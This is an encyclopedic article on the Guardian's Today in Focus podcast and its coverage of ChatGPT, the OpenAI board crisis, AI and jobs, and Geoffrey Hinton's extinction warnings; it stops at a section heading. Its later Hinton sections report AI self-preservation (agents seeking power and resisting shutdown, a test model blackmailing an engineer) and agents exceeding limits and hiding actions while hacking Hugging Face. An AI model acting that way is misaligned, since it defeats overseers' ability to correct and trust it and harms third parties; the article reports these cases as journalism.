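# The Guardian's Today in Focus podcast on ChatGPT, AI safety summits and AI risk

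## The podcast, its presenters and its AI episodes

*Today in Focus* is a news podcast that the British newspaper the Guardian releases every weekday. In most episodes, a presenter talks for about half an hour with one guest, usually the Guardian reporter covering the story. AI became a recurring subject in 2023. Guardian journalists discussed the boom that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, the crisis of November 2023 in which OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, and the warning by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people.

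Two other Guardian productions are easy to confuse with *Today in Focus*. *Science Weekly* is a separate podcast with its own presenters, and its team made the episodes on the Seoul and Paris rounds of the AI safety summits, the intergovernmental meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *Black Box* is a 2024 series on AI by Michael Safi, then a *Today in Focus* presenter, and parts of it also ran in the *Today in Focus* feed.

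### How the programme works

Sources differ slightly on when the podcast launched. Byrne's *Podcasting comes of age*, an article from the programme's first months, gives October 2018, while Tobitt's *What The Guardian has learned from five years of daily news podcasting* (2023) gives November. The two dates may be only days apart, since the first episode covered Jair Bolsonaro's election as president of Brazil, and he won the run-off on 28 October.

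The Guardian had started an earlier daily news podcast, *Newsdesk*, later called *Guardian Daily*, in 2006, but Christian Bennett, the newspaper's head of video and audio, told Byrne that it was hard then to make money from podcasts without direct sponsors. The 2018 programme had six audio journalists, who built each episode from a main story of about 15 minutes and an opinion piece. The main story could be an interview with a reporter or an outside guest, or a set of comments from people on the street. By December 2023 the team had grown to 14, and Safi told Tobitt that episodes usually ran for about half an hour. Play Podcasts, a directory, lists a median length of 26 minutes for 356 episodes from 2025 and 2026.

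Nicole Jackson, the executive producer at launch and later head of audio, told Tobitt that the team decided early on to use storytelling, with sound design and field recordings, rather than a round-table discussion. The presenter stands in for a listener who knows nothing about the subject, and the two, as Safi described it, "work it out step by step" with someone who does. Jackson added that the producers had learned to open each episode with a "mini story", because in a crowded market they had to win people over in the first minute.

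This approach suits episodes about AI because few listeners know the vocabulary. But when the presenter plays the beginner and there is only one guest, probably nobody in the studio can dispute that guest's reading of a technical question. Bennett told Byrne that the BBC has a charter to observe, whereas the Guardian is backed by a trust and can be opinionated. He said the Guardian must be fair, but its journalists "don't have to strive for the same sense of balance".

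Tobitt reported that Today in Focus had passed 250 million listens in November 2023. By the Guardian's own figures, 76% of its audience had listened for at least a year, 52% were women, and the share aged 25 to 34 was higher than average.

### The presenters

Anushka Asthana, previously the Guardian's joint political editor, presented the programme from its launch. Her successors, announced on 20 July 2021, were Safi, an international correspondent in Beirut, and Nosheen Iqbal, a reporter on the Observer, then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper. The Guardian's press release, which survives as Podnews' *Michael Safi and Nosheen Iqbal announced as new presenters*, said that Asthana was leaving that month and that Safi and Iqbal would join in the coming weeks, each presenting different episodes. Their first appearances may therefore fall a little after July. Rachel Humphreys, already a presenter,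 stayed on.

The arrival of Helen Pidd, previously the Guardian's north of England editor, is harder to date. In December 2023 Tobitt still counted two main hosts, Safi and Iqbal. Pidd was presenting by 10 May 2024. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Today in Focus* describes that day's episode, in which a political correspondent tells her what heavy local election losses meant for Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. A 2024 description in The Guardian's *Today in Focus* names Safi and Pidd as hosts, but no longer Iqbal.

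The next change came in the summer of 2025. Safi was still presenting on 22 June, when he spoke to two colleagues about the American bombing of Iran. InPublishing's *The Guardian announces new appointments* reports that he moved to a new job presenting narrative podcasts, that Pidd was confirmed as a presenter of *Today in Focus*, and that Iqbal returned to the podcast as a presenter. The article is undated, but another journalist it names was due to start in September.

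Annie Kelly became a third presenter that autumn. Ponsford (2025), in *Guardian announces seven new hires in audio and video journalism*, reported her appointment on 3 October, and according to Podcasting Today's *The Guardian strengthens podcast team with major new hires*, she was to begin the following week. She had already reported a two-part story for the programme in April 2024, about a man whom drug gangs had exploited as a child.

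In the same round of appointments, Lucy Hough became the presenter of *Today in Focus Extra*, the short editions on breaking news. She went on to host *Today in Focus: The Latest*, a ten-minute evening edition in video and audio, released in the main feed at 5pm on weekdays. InPublishing's *The Guardian launches new video and audio podcast* reported the launch a day after it happened, but it is also undated. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Today in Focus* lists no edition of *The Latest* up to 30 October 2025, so the launch probably came after that date.

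### The technology reporters

Because the presenter plays the beginner, the podcast needs experts, and the Guardian had a small group to draw on for AI. Alex Hern was its UK technology editor. He covered technology there for 11 years before becoming The Economist's AI writer, according to SXSW London's *Alex Hern*, his speaker page for the festival. Dan Milmo is the global technology editor, and Blake Montgomery edits technology coverage at Guardian US. Chris Stokel-Walker is a freelancer. Metacast's *The AI chatbot* (2023), the listing for a podcast episode about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, lists him as a technology journalist and a contributor to TechScape, the Guardian's technology newsletter.

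The open episode lists show only one AI episode of *Today in Focus* with Hern as the guest, in June 2022. He appears once among the 100 entries that My Podcast Data holds for 28 March to 5 July 2024, in a 2 April episode about the stock market listing of Reddit, the discussion site. Eight weeks later he discussed AI on another Guardian podcast, *Science Weekly*. In The Guardian's *Election risks, safety summits and Scarlett Johansson* (2024), he took its presenter Madeleine Finlay through a week of AI news that included the Seoul summit. The lists contain nothing from 2023, the year in which he is most likely to have appeared often, so one is a minimum and his total can't be estimated from them.

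### June 2022: an engineer and a chatbot

Hern's 2022 episode was about LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a system Google built for conversation. LaMDA was a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT is based on the same technology. These models are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn the strengths of their connections from data. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Google trained LaMDA on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue, and its versions ranged from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters, the numbers that set those connection strengths.

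Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, was assigned to test LaMDA for prejudice, for example by asking it questions designed to reveal a bias against certain religions. According to a report from the American radio network NPR (Michigan Public, 2022), Lemoine, who says he is also a Christian mystic priest, kept the conversation going out of personal interest, to see what LaMDA would produce on religious topics. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he told NPR. He published a transcript under the title "Is LaMDA Sentient", which spread very quickly, and the Washington Post ran a profile of him. Google put him on paid leave, saying he had broken its confidentiality rules.

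*Today in Focus* covered the story that same month. According to the episode's description, which Lifeboat Foundation (2022) reproduced on its blog, Hern would report on recent developments in AI and on "how a Google employee became convinced an AI chatbot was sentient", meaning able to feel. This wording leaves open whether Lemoine was right.

*Science Weekly* was blunter in the title of its 16 June episode, The Guardian's *How Google's chatbot works* (2022), which continued "and why it isn't sentient". In the 12-minute episode, the AI researcher Kate Crawford explained to the presenter Ian Sample how LaMDA worked and why people should not worry, for now, about software being sentient. The daily programme had focused on a person, while the science programme focused on how the chatbot worked, which is roughly what Jackson's account of the format would suggest. LaMDA was in the news in June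 2022 because of what one man believed about it. Hardly any listeners could have tried it, and ChatGPT was still five months away.

### AI episodes from 2023 to 2025

Open podcast catalogues are patchy and give very different episode totals for The Guardian's *Today in Focus*, which has been active since 2018. Apple's page has 723 episodes, which cannot be the whole run because the Guardian had already made more than 600 by July 2021. Another directory, Podm8, gives a total of 1,755, about what a weekday programme would have reached by spring 2025.

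Titles with dates are scarcer, covering only 28 March to 5 July 2024, 17 February to 12 March 2025, and parts of June, September and October 2025. They omit all of 2023, including the episodes on ChatGPT, OpenAI and Hinton. They also omit January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. An episode on DeepSeek, copyright or the AI investment boom could easily fall in one of these gaps.

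In the stretches that survive, AI was seldom the main subject. None of the 100 entries from 2024 is mainly about it, although the Seoul summit took place in those weeks. A British general election was displacing many other subjects (24 of the 100 are short *Election Extra* editions). The 20 titles from February and March 2025 include no AI episode either, and the nearest is "The man with Elon Musk's chip in his brain". By 2024, however, the Guardian's description of the programme for podcast directories included AI in a long list of likely subjects.

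Four episodes from the period are wholly or substantially about AI. Directory entries rarely include the presenter's name, so only the guests are certain for three of them.

| Date | Title | Presenter or guests | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, undated; the series is from 2024 | Black Box: episode 3 – Repocalypse now | Michael Safi, presenter | The dangers and promises of AI for society |
| Undated, probably mid-2025 | Is AI about to steal your job? | Chris Stokel-Walker, guest | AI and white-collar work |
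| 30 September 2025 (31 minutes) | OnlyFans, AI girlfriends and 'stepdads': the porn industry in 2025 | Amelia Gentleman, guest | The future of the porn industry, including AI companions |
| 28 October 2025 (25 minutes) | Is London ready for driverless taxis? | Gwyn Topham and Johana Bhuiyan, guests | Self-driving cabs in American cities and in London |

The table includes *Black Box* because the Guardian re-released its third episode in the *Today in Focus* feed under the label "Revisited", which the programme uses for repeats. The feed also carries episodes of other shows. The 2024 list includes one from Guardian Australia's *Full Story* and one from *Politics Weekly Westminster*. An AI episode in the feed was therefore not always made by the *Today in Focus* team.

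The episode on jobs is the only one of the four that fits the usual pattern of one presenter, one guest and AI as the whole subject. The fullest account of it, Podcast Insider's *Is AI about to steal your job?*, looks machine-written and should be used with some care. It misspells the surname of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It also attributes to him a prediction that up to half of all white-collar jobs may vanish, whereas his widely reported warning of May 2025 was about entry-level ones. That warning is also the best clue to the episode's date.

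The outline is still believable. The episode opens with a translator who has brought ChatGPT into his work, a "mini story" of the kind Jackson described. Stokel-Walker then discusses Amodei's forecast, as well as IBM and the payments company Klarna, which had cut staff in favour of AI. Much of the argument is about agentic AI, meaning systems that complete tasks on their own. Amodei expects these systems to replace many workers, while others in the discussion expect jobs to change and people to adapt and keep working. The conversation ends with what governments should do about retraining.

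A later episode, *Will the backlash against AI turn violent?*, is undated but apparently from 2026. In it, the reporter Nick Robins-Early and the researcher Sean Fleming discussed an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and on the company's headquarters.

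## ChatGPT, OpenAI and AI products in daily use

### February 2023: "Are chatbots coming for your job?"

By early 2023 anyone could open ChatGPT and type a question. On 17 February Nosheen Iqbal presented "Are chatbots coming for your job?", with Chris Stokel-Walker as her guest. ChatGPT wrote the episode's introduction, which was a small test of the title's question because writing introductions is part of a podcast team's job. The episode then covered the race between the big technology companies and whether listeners should be worried or excited.

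That race had become public only the week before, when Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu all announced chatbots linked to search. Associated Press' *AI search engines can now chat with us, but glitches abound* (2023) attributes the rush to the popularity of ChatGPT. Microsoft was using technology from its partner OpenAI in a new version of the Bing search engine. Public chatbots already existed, but very large numbers of people now wanted to use them. The Week's *Chatbot wars* notes that Meta had released one, Blenderbot, in the US the previous summer.

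Google had the most to lose from chatbots, because people who get a direct answer have less reason to look through a page of links and advertisements. It accounted for 93% of search engine traffic to websites, according to *Google and Microsoft both announce AI-powered search*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In January the company had begun a "code red" effort in response. Its new chatbot, Bard, ran on LaMDA, the model that Blake Lemoine had come to believe had a soul. When Google showed examples of Bard's output, an astronomer noticed a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google lost roughly 8% of its market value. Such mistakes are typical of large language models, because a false sentence can be just as likely a continuation as a true one.

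Microsoft soon had trouble too. More than a million people joined the waiting list for the new Bing, but some early testers described conversations that turned disturbing. A week after appearing on *Today in Focus*, Stokel-Walker went on another podcast to explain whether the chatbot was "as terrifying as it sounds", according to the episode's Metacast listing. By then, people were worried about how chatbots behaved as well as what they might do to jobs.

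### November 2023: the crisis at OpenAI

By the autumn the news was about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Guardian's *He's back: Sam Altman and the chaos at the heart of the AI industry* (2023) is a 30-minute episode with Blake Montgomery as the guest. It came out on 24 November, a week after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. According to its description, the episode covers the "corporate drama" and explains what it meant for the future of AI.

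On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement, published by OpenAI (2023), gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned as the company's president.

Two days later Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, replaced Murati. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, another DeepLearning.AI article, even Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit.

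Most of the staff sided with Altman. More than 500 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A tale of two camps*, and Columbia Journalism Review put the number of signatures at over 700 within three days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, though he had helped to dismiss Altman.

Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board: Sutskever, Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed. Altman and Bret Taylor announced in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Taylor would chair the board and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, would be its third member.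 Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, and the new board promised an independent review.

### Why the board could dismiss him

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss a popular chief executive against the wishes of the company's biggest investor, although, as would normally be expected, the board did not last long afterwards. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people across most intellectual work, benefits everyone. This research needed more computing power than donations could pay for, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money and kept the nonprofit in charge of it.

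Microsoft's shares were in the for-profit arm, so it had no vote on the nonprofit's board. The independent directors owned no equity, so they would not lose money personally if the company's value collapsed. In their letter, employees said the board had even told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be "consistent with" its mission.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later told a jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. He said they don't run the organisation from day to day, but they choose and assess the chief executive, and may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026), which reported his evidence, noted that Elon Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour as an expert witness. But his account of what boards are for is fairly standard, and it matches OpenAI's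 own description of its structure in 2023.

The board's weakness was practical, because employees and Microsoft could take the people and the research elsewhere, leaving the directors in control of very little. Altman acknowledged this in a podcast interview quoted in California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. He said the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own kind.

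### Was the dispute about safety?

In the week of the episode, many journalists and commentators thought so. Columbia Journalism Review set out the two main versions at the end of November. In one, from Reuters, Altman's dismissal was partly due to a worrying advance by OpenAI researchers, a system known as Q* that could do basic mathematics. Other sources soon cast doubt on this story. In the other, Toner wanted AI development to slow down, while Altman wanted to speed it up. She had written an academic paper that he considered too critical of OpenAI and too kind to its rival Anthropic, and he had reportedly tried to get her off the board.

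The review that the new board had promised reached a different conclusion in March 2024. The law firm WilmerHale found "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. In the summary OpenAI published, the firm said the decision to remove him had not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board's original statement had accurately described its reasons. The old directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

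Taylor and Summers, two of the directors who had replaced the old board, oversaw that review, so it might deserve some suspicion. But the people who had dismissed Altman gave much the same reason under oath in the spring of 2026, in a lawsuit in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat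 With Musk*. Altman rejected these descriptions.

Murati's evidence is perhaps the most useful, because she had wanted Altman to stay and can't easily be dismissed as defending her own decision to remove him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Yet she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal, and feared that the company would fall apart without him.

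Safety played a part in Altman's dismissal, though less directly than early reports suggested. McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could oversee the company properly when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer, assuming the allegation was true, called such conduct unacceptable. In 2023 Sutskever said that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to reporting by the journalist Karen Hao cited in Fortune (2025). The directors seem to have dismissed Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, rather than to stop a dangerous product or slow research down. That loss of trust still mattered for safety, because a board needs reliable information from its chief executive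 to supervise it.

The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge dismissed Musk's claims because the jury found he had sued too late. By then OpenAI had restructured, and the nonprofit board no longer had sole control of the for-profit arm. Montgomery had to explain the crisis only two days after it ended, when almost none of this evidence was available.

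### AI in ordinary life, 2025

Two episodes from the autumn of 2025 dealt with AI as part of another subject, and neither episode's description presents it as a novelty. On 30 September Amelia Gentleman reported from Europe's biggest pornography conference on where the industry was going. The episode's title mentions both the subscription site OnlyFans and "AI girlfriends", which are chatbots that act as romantic or sexual partners. On 28 October Gwyn Topham and Johana Bhuiyan discussed how driverless taxis, which the episode's description on My Podcast Data calls "a staple in some US cities", would cope with London's streets.

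### March 2026: "Should we be boycotting ChatGPT?"

The programme's next major episode on ChatGPT, *Should we be boycotting ChatGPT?* (11 March 2026), assumed that listeners knew the product, and probably that many of them paid for it. The guest was Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian and author who was campaigning for people to stop using it. The fullest account of the episode is another Podcast Insider summary that looks machine-written, though its outline matches what Bregman was saying elsewhere that month.

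Bregman had been enthusiastic about ChatGPT, which he thought could make people more productive and creative. He changed his mind after finding QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI's work for the American government. He said OpenAI's technology helped the immigration enforcement agency ICE recruit agents and supported the Pentagon's military operations. He also accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and its safety promises, the same charge that Musk's lawyers put to a jury two months later.

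Bregman also argued that boycotts succeed when they are specific, aimed at one target and easy to join, and that cancelling a subscription is one of the easiest forms of protest. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a LinkedIn post in which he compared the campaign to the Montgomery bus boycott, which did not try to challenge all of American segregation at once. On the podcast he said, "I think we can actually take this company down," and urged listeners to cancel, tell other people and consider alternatives.

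The most awkward objection for Bregman is that someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, would still be paying a military supplier. A participant in the same forum discussion, *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in December to let the American government use its AI for missile and cyber defence. Bregman's answer, in VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026), was that Anthropic had "proved they had principles" and that its head was willing to put the company at risk for them. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful military use, and the company's response greatly improved the forum participant's opinion of it as well. The two companies do differ, but over the conditions of military work. That difference supports a boycott of OpenAI for accepting worse terms much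 more than it supports a boycott of every company that works with the military.

According to the forum discussion, more than 1.2 million people had joined the campaign. Taylor had written in 2023 that ChatGPT was already part of daily life for "hundreds of millions" of people, so those who joined would amount to less than 1% of its users. In May 2026, two months after the episode, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The campaign could still have cost it money, especially if those who left were paying subscribers, but taking the company down was a very ambitious goal.

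Unlike Stokel-Walker and Montgomery, who had come on as journalists to explain a subject, Bregman came on to persuade listeners to act, and he brought practical instructions. The title was still a question, and according to the summary he answered the objection that boycotts of technology companies don't work, so the episode gave at least some attention to the case against him. Even so, the one-guest format works better for explaining than for campaigning, since a presenter is unlikely to know the terms of Anthropic's defence contracts.

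### What happened to the jobs

The title of the February 2023 episode was about anyone's job. By mid-2025 the worry had become more specific, and Stokel-Walker was still among those journalists asked about it. According to Podcast Insider's summary, a speaker in his second *Today in Focus* episode on the subject called it "an interesting second industrial revolution moment". He was also a guest on The Times' podcast episode *Inside the AI workplace* (2025). According to the episode's description, entry-level jobs had fallen by a third since ChatGPT launched. The timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the fall, since employers cut junior hiring for many other reasons.

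Studies from 2026 give better evidence about the cause by comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no clear fall in the total number of employees. But in Canada, Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reported Statistics Canada's finding that hiring of young people had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI. These results don't support the fear that chatbots would soon replace workers in general, but they do suggest that people starting out in office work have reason to worry, at least in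 some countries.

Some specialists still think the alarm is overdone. In LSE's *Don’t Believe the Hype About AI Job Displacement* (2026), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh and the virtual reality specialist Lauren Wong argue that AI isn't good enough to do people's jobs, and that people can choose to develop it in ways that support workers. The first argument gets weaker as AI improves. The second is more durable, but it depends on employers and governments making that choice, and a 23-year-old looking for a first job has little influence over it.

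## Extinction warnings and present harms: the Geoffrey Hinton interview and Black Box

On 9 May 2023, *Today in Focus* released an episode based on Alex Hern's interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Hinton, then 75, had spent decades working on neural networks and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work. Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned specifically to talk about the dangers of unchecked AI development.

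Hinton gave many interviews that month and didn't make his whole case in any one of them. By 4 May other outlets were quoting what he had told the Guardian, mostly on the last step of his argument, whether anyone could do anything about the danger. The earlier steps below come from his other interviews and talks.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton's argument starts with how a neural network learns. At first its connection strengths, or weights, are random and its answers are useless. The training program measures how wrong each answer is, works backwards through the network to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error. Hinton's research on this method, called backpropagation, is one reason people call him a godfather of AI, according to MIT Sloan's coverage of a talk he gave in early May. After enough repetitions the network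 can recognise a face or continue a sentence, but no programmer has written the rules it follows. What it has learned is in the weights, which are very hard to interpret.

Hinton had long assumed that such networks were weaker than the brain. According to KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023), an NPR report, he changed his mind because a chatbot he was testing at Google seemed to understand a joke and because he came to believe that AI with more general intelligence than a person was "maybe only five years away" rather than 30 to 50. The joke is weak evidence by itself, because fluent text easily impresses readers, as Google's LaMDA affair had shown a year earlier.

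His point about copying is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how clever a chatbot seems. *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he made it to the BBC a week before the podcast episode. A company can run many copies of one network, all with the same weights. Each copy trains on different data and computes how its weights should change. The copies then pool these changes, so each has what any of them learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and a pupil has to make sense of them. Copies of the largest version of LaMDA could exchange adjustments to 137 billion weights at once, while a spoken sentence contains a few dozen words at most.

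This fairly describes how companies train large models, but it fits the chatbots of 2023 less well. Their weights generally stayed fixed after release, so a conversation with one user did not instantly update every other copy.

In the BBC interview, Hinton also said why a capable system might seek control: if it can set its own subgoals, it may decide that it needs more power. He explained this more fully in a later interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). An AI agent has to be able to work out intermediate steps, he said, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America has to get to an airport first. In his view, an agent is likely to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. It also has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it couldn't then finish its task. In October 2023 Hinton warned on the American programme *60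 Minutes* that such systems might manipulate people to prevent a shutdown, according to Fortune (2023).

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, disagrees. The interviewer in the Digital Watch transcript says LeCun thinks developers would have to design bad intentions into a system. Hinton argues that a system with a goal and the ability to plan could grab power without bad intentions. But not every capable system would necessarily do so, because one that also cared about obeying people would have a reason not to. The disagreement is about whether developers can reliably make a system care about obeying people.

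Hinton was not optimistic in 2023 because he knew of no examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, The Decoder (2023) reported. He told the Guardian that he wished he had "a nice solution" but was "not a policy guy" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He also told the newspaper that he was a socialist and that "the means of computation" should not be in private hands. He thought Google had behaved as responsibly as a company can under capitalism, but ultimately had to answer to its shareholders. Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House had all contacted him since his resignation.

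Hinton did not support the best-known proposal of the time, an open letter calling for a pause in AI research. More than 30,000 people had signed it, according to KUNC, but it didn't make sense to him. He thought nobody was likely to be able to limit AI development.

### The extinction statement and its critics

Three weeks after the episode, Hinton did sign a statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, also signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the Center's post *Statement on AI Extinction*, executives from Microsoft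 and Google signed, but none from Meta, LeCun's employer.

The sentence gave no probability, date or mechanism and proposed no policy. People who agreed on little else could therefore sign it easily, and the head of an AI company could sign without promising to change anything.

Many critics thought that warnings like this did harm. As "tech bosses raise the doomsday alarm", others call it a distraction from AI's real and less sensational dangers, according to the introduction to a broadcast discussion that included the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with AI's effects on society. Politicians and journalists have limited time, and attention to a possible takeover leaves less for biased software or fake images. The warnings may also suit the companies. A product that could end the world sounds extremely powerful, and an executive who worries in public about the distant future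 can look responsible while avoiding questions about current customers.

In The Naked Scientists' *Godfather of AI steps down and 'regrets work'*, a researcher discussing Hinton's resignation said he thought more about current and near-term risks because they were more concrete and "staring us in plain sight". He did not suggest that the extinction warnings had an ulterior motive.

The signatories came closest to replying in the preamble to their statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes it as acknowledging "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and explaining that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe ones. Hinton was concerned about both present and future harms. In October 2023 he told *60 Minutes* that his biggest immediate worry was unemployment, and he urged governments not to build battlefield robots.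 Lambert (2023), who profiled him for the New Statesman, found that critics who disagreed with him about the pace of change still wanted more research and oversight.

The suspicion about motives is reasonable in the case of Altman, who signed the statement while selling the technology. It is much less convincing against Hinton, who gave up his job to speak, or Bengio, a university professor. A speaker's motive also does not settle whether the warning is true. The worry about attention is harder to dismiss, though some measures would help with both kinds of harm, such as having an outside tester check a system for racial bias as well as deception.

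The philosopher Carissa Véliz made a newer version of the objection in *Beware the AI Prophets*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Maybe. She argues that a prediction is a command in disguise. If enough employers believe that AI will do people's jobs next year, they buy it, reorganise their companies and make the forecast come true. Her argument works well for executives' forecasts about jobs but less well for Hinton's warning, since he wants people to prevent what he warns about.

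The open listings include no *Today in Focus* episode devoted to the distraction objection, but they lack the titles from 2023, when the objection was most in the news. The Guardian's audio journalists did report on the harms that the critics wanted to hear more about, mainly in *Black Box*, Michael Safi's 2024 series.

### Hinton's position in 2025 and 2026

In the July 2025 interview, Hinton, who had by then won a Nobel Prize, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at about 20%, while admitting that such figures are "all just gut feelings". In May 2023 he had given a figure of 50% in The Spectator Australia's *'We may be history'* (2023), as the sort of estimate to use when people understand very little. Neither figure was a measurement, so the drop doesn't mean that he had become calmer.

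He also gave a new example, in which a language model tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, though nobody had trained it to do that. He was probably referring to a test that Anthropic published in May 2025, in which the engineer and the company were invented. The model's behaviour fits his argument about self-preservation, but the test was designed to elicit blackmail.

Later that year, in Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he proposed solving this by giving AI something like a mother's care for her child. A baby is far less intelligent than its mother but still gets much of what it needs from her, so the relationship is an exception to what he had told the Guardian in 2023. However, evolution produced that care over millions of years, and developers don't know how to train it into a neural network or check that it is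 there.

After briefing American senators in September 2026, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He wanted the government to have independent evaluators test models, and compared this with how the US drug regulator checks medicines. He said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not like its brakes.

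He had also refined the argument about subgoals. If someone asked an AI to reduce carbon dioxide, a moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, whereas a really smart one would realise that people had asked because they wanted a better world. Greater intelligence can therefore help AI systems understand what people mean. But the systems also have to care about people, and Hinton said that at present "their main concern is not our well-being".

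The main new evidence came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their instructions were to work out how to exploit a software flaw. They collaborated and hid what they were doing from the researchers. The attack shows that agents will deceive people and break out of their limits to complete a task, a claim Hinton mostly had to argue from theory in 2023. It is weaker evidence that an AI system would try to take lasting control of anything.

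On 13 October the Guardian published another interview with Hinton, by Leyland Cecco. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hinton gave people "a couple of years" to adapt. It also reported his reply to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and that his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction was not scientific. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

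Huang has a point about Hinton's record. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and in the 2025 interview he admitted being wrong "by about a factor of three". He had already conceded that his numbers were guesses. But the bus comparison works about as well at 5% as at 20%, so Hinton's case for precautions doesn't depend on the exact figure as long as the risk is more than negligible, which Huang disputes.

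On the day of the interview, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists signed an open letter about AI models capable of hacking. They wanted a global organisation to write rules for containing such models and to record any escapes. In November, Hinton said he expected AI to cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, possibly a blackout (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He repeated the comparison to Channel 4 News, but was pleased that Anthropic was warning people about its own technology (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) described that month's Hinton Lectures, where he spoke alongside the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, as "a three-year alarm bell".

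### Black Box: from Hinton to a wrongful arrest

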